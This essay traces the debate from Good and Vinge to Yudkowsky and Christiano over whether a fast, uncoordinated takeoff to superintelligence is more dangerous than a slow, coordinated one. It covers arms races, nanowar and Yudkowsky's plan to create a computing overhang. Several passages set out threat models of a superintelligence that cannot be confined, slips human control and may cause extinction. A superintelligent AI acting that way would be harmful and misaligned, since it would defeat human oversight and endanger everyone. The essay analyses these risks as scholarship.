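# Is a fast, disorderly transition to superintelligence more dangerous than a slow, coordinated one? The argument from the early Singularity debates to 2026

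## What the claim says: speed, continuity and coordination

Superintelligence is an intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Writers on AI call the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff. Since the 1990s they have argued over whether a fast, disorderly takeoff would be more dangerous than a slow one under agreed rules. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, thought it would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later helped found an institute to build a superintelligent AI, wanted to reach superintelligence quickly because he feared that a war with new kinds of weapons might break out first. Others trusted public regulation, or having many parties of roughly equal strength.

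### The intelligence explosion

Nearly everyone in the dispute started from an argument by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an essay that most later writers date to 1965, imagined a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The argument has three steps:

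1. People build such a machine.
2. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so the machine can design better machines than people can.
3. Those better machines can do the same in turn, and the result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

A few years earlier Good (1962) had sketched a way to get there. The builders would start with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then make one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then a "baby Newton" for a small percentage more. They would educate it, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. If going from baby to Newton adds only a few per cent to the cost, the last stage could pass very quickly.

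Good favoured haste, and his essay opens by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge quotes this condition. Two later, widely read papers, by Yudkowsky and by the philosopher David Chalmers, end their quotation just before it, although most of the later argument about danger is about that condition.

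Good thought it more probable than not that people would build such a machine within the twentieth century. The three steps do not settle how long the explosion would take. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument with a rough time for each step: human-level AI will arrive before long; soon after, AI beyond the most intelligent human; and soon after that, AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. By "soon after" he meant within decades, though he thought "within years" a reasonable guess for the last step. He also separated the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which needs only faster computers. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of the designers' work. Once the designers are themselves programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and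 so on, so the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total. Chalmers points out that either explosion could happen without the other, since machines might get faster without becoming more intelligent, or become more intelligent only slowly.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that machine intelligence would grow so quickly. He notes that even if it doubled every two years, it would need twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and that good ideas usually get harder to find as a field matures. Chip-makers kept up the doublings of Moore's law between 1971 and 2014 only by spending far more on research, as the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. This is a serious objection to a fast takeoff, but a weaker one to takeoff in general. Superintelligence would not arrive if returns fell so steeply that growth flattened out early,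 but a gentler fall would still allow a slow takeoff over twenty years.

### The lists and the institutes

The early debate took place mostly outside universities. Its best-known text is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), from a symposium that a NASA research centre sponsored in March 1993. Vinge took up Good's intelligence explosion under a name he had used for a decade, the Singularity. By this he meant the point at which greater-than-human intelligence comes into being and human forecasts stop working. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. A separate AI was only one of the routes he listed. Large networks might "wake up", people might become superhuman by working very closely with computers, or biologists might improve the brain. Raising human intelligence instead of building a separate AI is called intelligence amplification, or IA.

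Much of the debate took place on the Extropians mailing list. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, listed its favourite topics: spectacular technology, futuristic science, "intricate and anarchocapitalistic ethics", and heated debate about policy in the remote future. Public regulation probably had little appeal there. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, then a health-policy scholar at Berkeley, tried to start a more disciplined discussion. He invited 34 people to comment for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and then anyone could join the discussion on the list for two weeks in September. The posts that Hanson kept include several by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) on whether humans could understand their successors at all.

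A standing complaint about the Extropians was that they said too little about what to do now. Yudkowsky started a Singularitarian mailing list in April 1999 and published *The Plan to Singularity* in January 2000. He wrote that he did not mean the plan as speculation: "I intend to spend my life making it real." He also started a second list, SL4, whose first email Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates to 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", from a scale of how far an idea lies beyond the technology a person is used to. A participant recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that the list covered all kinds of wild ideas, but that artificial general intelligence was the big one. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, followed on 27 July 2000, and Yudkowsky noted that it made much of the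 plan obsolete.

The other centre was the Foresight Institute, which Christine Peterson and Eric Drexler founded in 1986, the year Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* was published. Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology, in which tiny machines called assemblers would manufacture things with atomic precision and could also build copies of themselves. This raised two fears. One was grey goo, in which self-copying machines run out of control and consume the biosphere. The other was nanowar, a war fought with nanotechnological weapons, which could start without any accident if states distrusted one another. Mark Gubrud argued in a paper in the Foresight Institute's archives that, if assemblers are feasible, the world will eventually need an integrated international security system, and that relying on each country's own strength leads toward the next world war. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays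 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reported that Drexler now held that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines, which removed part of the basis for the fear of grey goo. His correction came after most of the mailing-list debate, and it does not reduce the risk of nanowar, since ordinary factories can also make weapons.

### Four separate questions

The wiki of the discussion site LessWrong defines a hard takeoff as an abrupt, local increase in capability that takes minutes, days or months. This definition combines speed, abruptness and locality. A fourth property, whether the people involved are working together, is usually implied by the word "disorderly" rather than stated. Each of the four can vary independently.

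Writers classify takeoffs by duration in different ways. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, said that a hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious precursors, while a soft one would take years, and people might not even agree on when it began and ended. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses three categories, which the forum post *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* sets out: fast takes minutes, hours or days, moderate takes months or years, and slow takes decades or centuries. A two-year takeoff is therefore soft for Vinge and moderate for Bostrom. The distinction that matters for danger is whether institutions have time to respond. Hours to months is too short for most of them, so it is useful to call a takeoff of that length "hard" or "fast", and one that takes years or decades "soft" or "slow".

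Nobody on the lists could say which it would be, and some said so openly. In a January 1999 exchange with a correspondent who spoke of "hours or days", Billy Brown, a regular contributor, estimated the speed of a seed AI (Yudkowsky's term for an AI, at first below human level, designed to improve its own design repeatedly). He assumed a hundredfold boost from fast hardware and another hundredfold from being a program. The AI would then work ten thousand times faster than a human programmer, but a job of one person-year would still take it almost an hour. Major redesigns would take several person-years each, so Brown, in *RE: Paths to Uploading*, expected the first few rounds to be slow enough to watch. He added that the true speed could plausibly be anything from a thousandth to a billion times that of a human programmer. The same one-year job would take a thousand years at the bottom of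 that range and about three hundredths of a second at the top.

Continuity means that capability rises without large jumps. The researcher Katja Grace measures jumps in years of past progress, so a ten-year discontinuity is a single advance equal to ten years of the earlier trend. Progress can be continuous and still very fast. In one model of Bostrom's that Thorstad describes, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. The curve has no jumps, but all growth beyond the thousandfold mark happens in about the last three days. Progress could also be discontinuous but slow, with decades between large jumps.

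Accounts of the transition also differ on where it happens. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes one system that reinvests its gains in its own software and hardware and so outgrows everyone else. He contrasts this with a view he attributes to Hanson, in which no single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of total progress and growth speeds up across the whole economy. Hanson's economy would double in somewhere between a month and a year, where today's takes decades. Calling his view "slow", as people often do, obscures his disagreement with Yudkowsky, which is about whether one project can pull away from the rest. A transition can be both fast and spread out. When Vinge (1998), in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, ranked the possibilities for the Extropians, his top bet was a "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution", meaning many small connected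 devices and no central project.

Coordination, finally, is the degree to which those building AI act under shared rules or agreements instead of racing. It is different from the number of builders, since a single project could be a joint venture of many governments or the winner of a race, and many projects could keep to common limits or undercut one another. A reader commenting on *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* distinguished a "collective" takeoff, in which many systems advance without competing in the short term, from a "multipolar" one, in which they compete. The multipolar case worried this reader most, because a quick winner would be the system best at winning, and a long contest would leave little for humanity.

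### Two corners out of four

Leaving continuity and location aside for a moment, speed and coordination give four cases.

| | Coordinated | Uncoordinated |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Governments agree beforehand on one joint project and on its safety tests. Its system then goes from human level to superintelligence in six weeks. | Two armies work in secret against each other and one system runs away within days: Vinge's "chaotic climax of a military arms race". |
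| **Slow** | Laboratories raise capability over fifteen years under shared inspection, and wait at each stage for outside testers to finish. | Rival firms and states raise capability over the same fifteen years, and each cuts its testing to keep up with the others. |

The claim that a fast, disorderly transition is more dangerous than a slow, coordinated one compares only two of the four combinations of speed and coordination, and it can be true for different reasons. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 40% for a fast, uncoordinated takeoff and 10% for a slow, coordinated one. If the chance is also 10% for a fast, coordinated takeoff and 40% for a slow, uncoordinated one, all the added risk comes from the lack of coordination. If those last two numbers are swapped, it all comes from speed. But if the chance is 5% for the fast, coordinated takeoff and 60% for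 the slow, uncoordinated one, perhaps because a fifteen-year race gives rivals more time to start a war, a faster takeoff is safer with or without coordination, even though the original claim is still true.

A defender of the claim can answer that the other two corners are mostly empty. Racing makes people hurry, and a four-day takeoff leaves no time to negotiate a treaty, so speed and disorder tend to occur together. This is partly right and may be good enough for forecasting, but it is much less help in choosing a policy. A government can slow its own laboratories without any agreement, which may move the world from the top right to the bottom right, or it can sign an agreement on safety tests that slows nobody down. To decide whether either is worth doing, it needs to know the separate effects of speed and disorder.

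### How the words moved

The vocabulary makes all this harder, because its meanings were loose from the start. "Hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" were already familiar to the Extropians in September 1998, when Vinge used them as two of his three headings for planning (the third was that the Singularity does not happen, or that nobody can recognise it). A post from the same month, *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, described the enhancement of human intelligence as having "a relatively long takeoff time". On 8 January 1999 Brown (1999), in *RE: Major Technologies*, used "hard takeoff" for a scenario in which a whole society equipped with nanotechnology produces its first superintelligences "within a decade – possibly much sooner". Vinge's figure was 100 hours, so by his standard much of Brown's hard takeoff would count as soft. The terms stuck anyway, and in 2008 the blog post *Better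 word than "singularity"* proposed replacing "the Singularity" with "The Takeoff", partly on the ground that students of the subject regularly spoke of hard and soft takeoffs.

The term "slow takeoff" moved even further from its ordinary meaning. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses it for a takeoff in which the world economy speeds up visibly before it speeds up enormously, and he defines it by comparing how long world output takes to double. This definition rules out a sudden break from ordinary growth but allows very fast growth later. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, describes his "slow takeoff" as one that ends in hyperbolic growth, and reports that he thinks an intelligence explosion "very likely". So "slow" came to mean roughly "continuous". A continuous takeoff may even reach superintelligence earlier than an abrupt one, because useful AI is already speeding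 up AI research during years when little is happening yet in the abrupt scenario.

Christiano and Bostrom mean different things by a "slow" takeoff. Christiano expects a slow takeoff, while Bostrom, as Thorstad reports, thinks it highly likely that the takeoff will be fast or moderate. Bostrom's "slow" means decades or centuries. A takeoff can meet Christiano's definition and still finish in a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate. The two have other differences, but a smooth takeoff of four years would fit both predictions.

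## Vinge's case that an abrupt transition is the bad one

Vinge made his argument in two texts. In the 1993 essay, he explained why he thought nobody could stop the Singularity. In a talk to the Accelerating Change conference in September 2005, he asked how people might make the bad versions of it less likely. Only the talk compares a fast transition with a slow one.

### What people can still choose

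Vinge wrote in 1993 that animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection does, because a species tests a new design only by living or dying with it. People can try ideas in their heads first, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. A machine that ran such trials much faster than people do would open a gap as wide as the one between people and other animals. This comparison gave Good's intelligence explosion an evolutionary precedent. Vinge expected the start of the runaway to surprise even the researchers responsible, who would think they were only adjusting parameters in a model that had never done much.

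Vinge did not believe that governments could prevent this, even if all of them understood the danger and feared it. He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He also thought that confining a superhuman machine was impractical, and that rules strict enough to make one safe would leave it weaker than its unrestricted competitors.

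On this account, people keep some choice about how the process starts. Small things set off even the largest avalanches, and Vinge thought people were free to arrange the initial conditions, though he admitted that the right push might not be obvious. He had hoped that intelligence amplification (IA) would turn out to be safer. It is probably easier than building a separate AI, since evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in the human brain, and it would let people take part in the change. But after reviewing a list of IA projects, he was sure only that they deserved consideration and might give people more options. Some looked frightening in themselves. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

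So in 1993 Vinge had no safe route to offer, and he wrote almost nothing on whether a slow transition would be better. The closest he came was to say that he would be more comfortable looking at these events from a thousand years away than from twenty. He was still worried about the date in 2007, when he said in *Superhuman Imagination*, an interview with Reason, that many people, including Benjamin Franklin, would welcome a Singularity a thousand years off, and that the scary part was the chance of having it within twenty. But when a Singularity starts doesn't determine how long it takes, and one that starts in a thousand years could still be over in an afternoon.

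### The "Very Bad Thing"

By 2005 the length of the transition had become the main question. Vinge (2005) saw many reasons for hope if the takeoff was soft, although he granted that such a large change was plenty of cause to be nervous. He called a hard takeoff a "Very Bad Thing". In his view, it would begin so abruptly, with no more warning than an avalanche or earthquake, that it would look more like a natural disaster than a social or technical change, and it might well be beyond rational planning. In 1993 he had used the avalanche to show how much a small push can do, but here he used it to describe an event that happens too quickly for anyone to influence.

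Vinge named three ways a hard takeoff could begin. He gave each a single line in his notes for the talk, so deciding whether speed or a lack of coordination is to blame takes some interpretation.

The trouble with a "random, innocent experiment" is speed. No rival is pressing the researchers, and they may be careful people who don't know which experiment will work. Vinge described a more deliberate version in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008, quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*. In his version, a group tries the range of settings its general theory allows until one experiment works, and the result transforms the world within hours. If the same experiment took five years, the group could ask for help or switch it off. An agreement between laboratories would help only if it restricted such experiments beforehand.

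A marketing coup, which Vinge thought might be inadvertent, involves both failures. Presumably a firm sells a product whose powers it has not understood, and customers spread it around the world before anyone else has examined it properly. Competition explains why the firm did not wait to test the product further, and fast distribution explains why nobody can withdraw it.

The arms race is mainly a failure of coordination. A slower pace would not remove the danger, because two armies that took ten years over their systems would still be building them to defeat each other and hiding the results. But the race can also make the transition faster. In a later interview, *time will tell*, Marshall asked Vinge whether he expected a hard or a soft takeoff. Vinge thought that growing networks of people and computers could plausibly produce a soft one, and that the other routes might go either way,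 perhaps depending on whether there was a military arms race. On that view, a treaty between the armies would slow the transition as well as build trust, but it would not reduce the danger from the innocent experiment.

### Could it happen in an afternoon?

Vinge's estimate of the odds changed over time. In 1998 he thought a very hard takeoff was the most likely outcome, and in 2005 he said there were reasons to think a hard one plausible or even likely. In a March 2008 interview, which *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) published after his death, he said only that it was imaginable, and that most of his friends who discussed the Singularity found it "terribly unlikely". Gizmodo reported that Vinge expected the Singularity to be a hard takeoff, "probably". In the passage it quotes, "probably" refers to the cause, deliberate research, and Vinge then defends only the possibility of a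 hard takeoff.

Vinge used two analogies, the Slammer computer worm of 2003 and the arrival of human beings. As he remembered the studies, Slammer took about 20 minutes to saturate the machines it could reach worldwide. He suggested that other animals must have found even Stone Age hunters impossibly quick to adapt.

The worm shows how quickly finished software can spread across existing computers. It designed nothing, so it provides little evidence of how quickly a machine could improve itself. The rise of humans is better evidence, but only of relative speed, since Stone Age people were fast compared with natural selection and still took many thousands of years. Vinge's figure of 100 hours also requires an assumption about how fast the machine works. A mind that worked ten thousand times faster than people would do a century of human work in about 88 hours, if none of the work involved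 waiting for something in the physical world.

### The argument step by step

Vinge's conclusion caught on. LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* describes wide agreement that people should avoid a hard takeoff because of the risks. The reasoning behind it has roughly four steps, though he never numbered them:

1. If technology can produce superhuman intelligence, someone will produce it, whatever the law says.
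2. An abrupt transition leaves people no chance to plan.
3. Outcomes that nobody planned are mostly bad for people.
4. A transition that takes years leaves people able to steer.

If all four are true, people should give up on prevention and try for a soft takeoff.

Vinge repeated the claim about prohibition for the rest of his career. He told Reason that governments would have a very hard time blocking the Singularity, except through their power to blow up the world, and were somewhat more likely to pervert it. In 2008 he told Orban that suppressing a technology usually confines it to elites or the military and leaves the planning to self-appointed experts. These arguments make a good case against a ban by one country. They are weaker against a ban that every major power wants, where Vinge mostly asserts that temptation would win. They are weaker still against delay, because a rule that makes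 each stage take twice as long can delay the transition even if people eventually break it.

An abrupt transition takes away the chance to plan while it is happening, but people can still prepare beforehand. Engineers design buildings for earthquakes, for example, even though earthquakes come with almost no warning. Vinge's hard takeoff is both short and "without obvious precursors". A 100-hour transition that everyone had expected for ten years would be a different problem from one that nobody expected.

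Vinge has a fair reply. Engineers can prepare for earthquakes because there have been so many. In his notes for a 2007 talk, Vinge complained about other threats to civilisation that our range of experience is dangerously narrow, because we have only one history to learn from. This applies even more to a Singularity. He also told Orban that he hesitated even to talk about planning, because nobody yet knew which things were the most dangerous. So the claim holds in a narrower form. An abrupt transition removes the chance to correct a plan, and a first plan for something unprecedented will probably need correcting.

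Vinge's case depends heavily on the claim that unplanned outcomes are mostly bad, but he hardly argued for it. In 1993 he described how bad things could get, but not how likely the bad outcomes were. A superhuman machine would no more be our tool than people are the tools of rabbits. It might bring about our extinction, or a world in which minds of roughly human level survive as components of larger ones. In 1998 he wrote that his two basic claims, that superhuman intelligence is plausible and that the progress it brings would be harder to understand, left the form of the later world "not at all specified or restricted". According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (Vinge, 2007), he expected AIs to pass humans "with shocking suddenness" but doubted that they would exterminate anyone, because they would be wise enough to keep humans as a backup.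 He gave Marshall a different reason for hope, which was that the first superhuman minds would need little to live and would gain a lot from cooperation, so they would probably not wipe out the rest.

Neither reason is very comforting. A backup population has to exist, but it does not have to be large, free or happy. Cooperation is useful when the other side has something to offer, which is doubtful between minds as unequal as Vinge describes. A defender of the claim can also argue that human life depends on many conditions holding at once, and that a superintelligence that nobody designed with care has no particular reason to preserve them. It could cause human extinction without being hostile, just as people have driven many species to extinction while pursuing other goals.

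Still, if the other side of the Singularity is as unknowable as Vinge said, nobody can justify calling unplanned outcomes mostly bad. In 2005 he made the milder claim that it is hard to be optimistic about a hard takeoff, and his conclusion can rest on that. Someone who doesn't know whether a medicine will help or harm has good reason to start with a small dose, because they can stop. A slow transition has the same advantage over a fast one, as long as people really can stop it or change its course.

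The argument is weakest on whether people could steer a slow transition. Vinge told Orban that if the transition takes years, what humanity does in that time clearly matters. But people could affect the outcome without improving it. To steer, they would have to know which direction is better, and in 1993 Vinge was not sure they would. They would also have to act together, and the argument starts from competition strong enough to defeat every ban, which might also defeat every attempt to steer. Finally, they would have to notice the transition, which is hard if, as Vinge allowed, people cannot agree on when a soft takeoff began. In his essay for *IEEE Spectrum*'s special report on the singularity (2008), he added that a superhuman combination of humanity and its networks, the route he thought could plausibly be soft, was the version most likely to leave people arguing over whether anything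 had happened. A government still debating whether a takeoff has begun may not use the extra years to make it safer.

### Riding the curve

Vinge referred his audience to two books for the hopeful version, Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *Robot* (1999) by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, expected a "merger of biological and nonbiological intelligence", as the science journalist John Horgan quotes him in the *IEEE Spectrum* report. In the same issue, the robotics researcher Rodney Brooks writes that Kurzweil and his colleagues thought this could come about through faster progress in AI, or through direct connections between brains and computers, genetic engineering, and detailed brain scans that a computer could then run. They expected the result within two or three decades.

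In 1988, Moravec estimated the raw computing power of the brain, extended the trend in computer power, and projected that hardware able to support roughly human performance would be available by 2010. Vinge (2010) judged in July of that year that the hardware was still on track.

Moravec, who met Vinge at a conference in 1982, also disliked the word "singularity". Vinge told Orban that Moravec agreed with everything else. Moravec thought that someone who took part in the transition would find it smooth and intelligible, and said he meant to "ride that curve". Vinge partly conceded this in 1998, accepting that a person who became more than human would see a horizon that recedes as one approaches, where others saw a singularity.

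Whether a takeoff is fast or slow therefore depends on the person living through it. People who keep up have a soft takeoff, while their neighbours may have a hard one in the same years. Vinge found it unsettling that part of society could absorb immense changes and move away from the rest in this way. He did not think this would necessarily be a disaster, because people who were growing more intelligent would probably be kinder than most elites of the past.

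Even decades of steady progress in hardware could end in a very sudden takeoff, for a reason Vinge had seen in 1993. He expected the software to take many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had gone well beyond the human brain. The first program that worked would then have a large surplus of computing power available to it.

### Amplifying everyone

Vinge's one remedy in 2005, under the heading "Trying for a soft takeoff", was to push intelligence amplification as hard and as publicly as possible. This fits his view that bans fail, because it doesn't require anyone to hold back. Thousands of researchers were already doing the work, many without thinking about the Singularity. Amplified researchers could keep up as events approached the runaway, and the internet would let very large numbers of thoughtful people follow developments and give advice. The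 projects he had listed in 1993 were modest: tournaments for teams of one human and one chess program, software that helps a group work as a unit, and decision aids in which user and program guide each other. Reason's *Rainbows and Artificial Intelligence* reports that he was still recommending the chess teams years later, in an exchange with the *New York Times*.

Vinge admitted that all this might not slow the transition. So despite the heading, he was proposing to speed up the people watching it, which turns Moravec's idea into a policy. This could even bring the runaway closer, since he also thought advances in intelligence amplification would often be useful for AI.

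His friend Mike Gannis had a more basic objection. He argued that humans carry millions of years of "bloody baggage" that may be suicidal in present conditions, while a machine designed from scratch could be much less destructive. If people insisted on turning themselves into gods, Gannis said, he would trust only himself to go first.

Vinge accepted all of this except the joke. He argued that because nobody can ban secret military research on IA, governments and others should encourage public research, and as many people as possible should benefit from it. He thought humanity as a whole was already wiser than any one person, and that technology could draw on that wisdom gradually. He made the same case to Orban, saying that hundreds of millions of people were online, almost all of them of good will, and that together they surpassed any elite.

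Amplifying everyone would prevent a sinister elite from dominating, but each person would keep the same aggressive baggage and be more capable of acting on it. Vinge had described a similar danger to Reason magazine, saying that if no Singularity came, technology might eventually let anyone "having a bad hair day" devastate a continent. A crowd gives better advice than its average member because the errors partly cancel out, but one person's attack does its damage however kind the others are. Wide amplification is safer than narrow amplification only if defence is at least roughly as easy as attack, and Vinge did not argue that it is. Gannis assumed a machine that nobody had built to fight, which an arms race would not produce.

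By 2010 Vinge had also conceded that extreme IA would not be especially safe if it happened abruptly, because people are naturally bloody-minded, though he said it could come gradually. That makes the remedy partly circular, since IA was supposed to give people a soft takeoff but now needs one to be safe. He also thought that biology would fall behind in the end. Amplified humans could keep up with the early events and perhaps influence them, but that is much less than steering them.

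Vinge still did not want to delay the Singularity. He considered nuclear war between states the most likely threat to human existence, and told Reason that tens of thousands of warheads might have gone off within days at some point between 1970 and 1990, perhaps without any conscious political decision. He thought the Singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. Someone who fears both nuclear war and an abrupt transition, as he did, should want the takeoff to begin early and proceed slowly.

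## Nanotechnology and the case for hurrying

Vinge thought the danger of nuclear war was a reason to want the Singularity early, but he never drew up a schedule. Yudkowsky drew one up because he feared a war fought with nanotechnology. In 1999 and 2000 he argued that molecular nanotechnology would probably arrive within about ten years and that the world would not survive it for long, so people had to build a superintelligent AI first. This was the strongest early argument against going slowly. It owes a lot to Drexler, who started from similar fears in 1986 but reached a more cautious conclusion.

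### The first assemblers and the balance of power

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) assumed that one party, which he called the "leading force", would build assemblers first. He expected it to answer to a government or an alliance, because assemblers would matter so much militarily. Even a careful leader would face a dangerous period, because weapons would become possible before defences did. A harmful self-copying machine is far simpler to design than a system that can stop it, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system, and building the defences would itself require assemblers.

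The existing balance of power would not survive this period. Until then, a country could fall several years behind in technology and still keep a rough military balance. With fast replicators or advanced AI, Drexler wrote, a lag of a single day could be fatal. Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, one of the papers that later convinced Yudkowsky, explains why. Suppose self-copying factories double in number every fifteen minutes, which Gubrud thought possible. A country that starts an hour after its rival is four doublings behind and faces sixteen times as many factories, or 256 times as many if it starts two hours late. The race might use up the available matter and energy within hours, but an advantage of only a few to one could allow a successful first strike. Each side would therefore want to start building at the first suspicion, and to attack while it was ahead.

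Drexler rejected most of the obvious responses. A ban in the democracies alone would fail for the reason Vinge later gave, and the lead would pass to a more repressive state. A worldwide ban had two problems. First, there is no natural place to stop, because biochemistry leads to nanotechnology, and ordinary computing to AI, in small steps that each bring medical and economic benefits. Second, inspectors could not rule out a secret laboratory, because the replicators are microscopic and the software is intangible. Enforcing a ban by conquest would mean occupying countries with nuclear weapons. A secret crash programme would leak, and the Soviet Union might attack while it still could.

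He took joint development with the Soviet Union more seriously. The two countries had flown a space mission together in the 1970s, and he thought a shared project might be easier to negotiate than a treaty in which each side tries to hinder the other. But a shared project would only produce a balance, which need not be stable, because the side that strikes first can still win, as with two evenly matched gunmen who have drawn their weapons.

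The remaining option was for the cooperating democracies to stay ahead without threatening anyone else's territory. He believed they already led in software and biotechnology. They would use their lead to gain time. The public would get limited assemblers that could make only what they were programmed to make. Researchers would experiment in sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, which would burn their contents if anyone broke in. The democracies might also destroy the records of how they had made the first assemblers. Meanwhile, they would develop "active shields", automatic defences that work somewhat like an immune system. AI would do much of the design work, since systems a million times faster than human engineers could do a million years of engineering in one year.

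This is an argument for being ahead rather than for hurrying. Drexler wanted the democracies to have a large enough lead that they could be careful, and he feared they would panic if they thought they were losing it. He also thought it could be useful to delay particular dangers until defences were ready. But a lead that reassures one side frightens the other, especially if one day is enough to decide a war. Drexler's answer was to make the project as open as possible, invite the Soviets to take part, and give it institutions that would be hard to repurpose. That might have helped, but the Soviet government would still have had to trust its main enemy with the power to destroy it.

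Gubrud thought it implausible that anyone would get such a lead. The relevant research was spread over many countries, and a crash effort might gain a few years at great expense. Nuclear weapons would remain a deterrent until nanotechnology was very refined. He accepted that a country far enough ahead might disarm all its rivals, perhaps with few casualties, and he expected the fear of such a lead to start an arms race even if no country gained one.

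### Yudkowsky's deadline

Yudkowsky set out his reasoning in mailing-list posts and then at length in *The Plan to Singularity*. It comes to this:

1. At the current rate, nanotechnology will arrive soon, and before AI.
2. Its first uses will be destructive.
3. Nobody can prevent its development.
4. Only a superintelligence could prevent the catastrophe that follows.
5. People should therefore build a superintelligent AI before nanotechnology arrives.

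The dates came from a method he called "Current Rate No Singularity". For each technology, he estimated when it would arrive if progress continued at its present pace and none of the others came first to speed it up. For nanotechnology, he started with the date 2015, which *Wired* had attributed to Drexler, and adjusted it for later developments. He estimated a 50% chance of arrival by 2012 and a 95% chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020. He then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier because of recent breakthroughs and investments. He put AI at 2020, and uploading, which means copying a human mind onto a computer, at 2040.

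On these estimates, AI would arrive about ten years too late and uploading about thirty years too late. But Yudkowsky thought AI was easy to invest in and fairly easy to speed up, while uploading was much harder to speed up. He therefore set a target of 2010 for AI, and preferably 2005. When Yudkowsky (2000) announced the plan on New Year's Day, he gave only the 2010 date, and only if work began soon. In the plan itself, he worried that the real deadline might be closer to 2005, which he called "not impossible" but "damned tenuous".

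In the year before the plan, he changed his argument for why the first uses of nanotechnology would be destructive. Brown (1999) quotes him on 5 January predicting that researchers would naively publish what they knew and that someone would reduce the Earth to grey goo. A year later he considered nanowar far more likely than grey goo, and far deadlier. He expected powerful organisations to develop the military uses as fast as they could, shut everyone else out, and turn at once to blackmail or attack, while individuals inside them tried to seize control. He admitted that he found the details hard to picture and had found no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or how long each would take, which is a large gap in an argument about deadlines.

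Others found the war scenario convincing. *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) in 2005, argues that nuclear deterrence and countries' dependence on trade had prevented a third world war, and that nanotechnology would weaken both. Deterrence would become less reliable, and countries would depend less on trade because they could make whatever they needed from local materials.

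Yudkowsky based his claim that nobody could stop dangerous nanotechnology on the rule of thumb that you should assume at least one person in any large group will do the thing you are worried about. The rule is sensible, but it also applies to AI. If someone will always build dangerous nanotechnology, someone will also build a dangerous AI, and the rule gives no reason to expect the careful builders to finish first.

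The superintelligence was supposed to be powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe, but Yudkowsky did not promise that it would be kind. In a March 1999 message that Brown quotes, he called its treatment of humanity a "fifty-fifty coinflip". He added that, even after allowing for everything that had to happen first, this chance was about ten times the chance of all other happy outcomes combined. Since it could be at most 50%, he was giving every good future without AI a combined chance of about 5% or less. An even bet on AI greatly improves the odds for someone that pessimistic, but it is a terrible choice for someone who thinks the world has a 70% chance of coping with nanotechnology.

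Yudkowsky also planned to move fast without much coordination. He wanted AI to grow as quickly as the Web had, through free, open-source software and an industry built on AI tools for programmers. He asked people who preferred different routes to the Singularity not to sabotage one another, because the fighting would make nanowar more likely. But he wanted his supporters to be ready to oppose or evade government regulation of AI, and thought they might have to move the project to Australia or China. After founding the institute, he dropped the plan for an open-source industry in favour of a small private team, which he hoped could do the job with fewer resources.

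In January 2001 Yudkowsky told the Extropians that he expected the Singularity in 2008, though his range still went up to 2020. His reasons were that he believed he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers, he had cut his estimate of the computing power it needed at least a thousandfold, and nanotechnology had moved faster than he had expected.

### If nanotechnology comes first

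*The Plan to Singularity* also has a section on what to do if nanotechnology arrives before AI. The first priority would be survival stations, probably in space. They would have to keep people alive indefinitely, hold enough of them to grow into a proper culture, be ready before military nanotechnology arrived, and be out of the way of any fighting. Yudkowsky put the survival of the species above that of individuals, including himself, because he thought any surviving civilisation would eventually build an AI. In the short term he imagined little more than paying for a paper on what a station would need.

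Yudkowsky thought the most effective measure would be for programmers to design a seed AI that was too demanding for any existing computer, then run it once nanotechnology produced much faster ones. The extra computing power might make up for the program's lack of intelligence, much as it had in chess. By his figures, Deep Blue was examining two billion moves a second when it beat Garry Kasparov, who was examining two. If this worked, the Singularity would follow nanotechnology by little more than the time it took to build the first nanocomputer.

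Later writers call this an overhang, in which resources lie unused until something lets an AI exploit them, and progress is then abrupt. Vinge had expected one to arise by accident because software would lag behind hardware, but Yudkowsky proposed to create one on purpose. His plan amounts to arranging a hard takeoff with a program that nobody has been able to test at full scale. This makes sense if nanowar might begin during any week of delay, but without that assumption it is close to the worst way to introduce a superintelligence.

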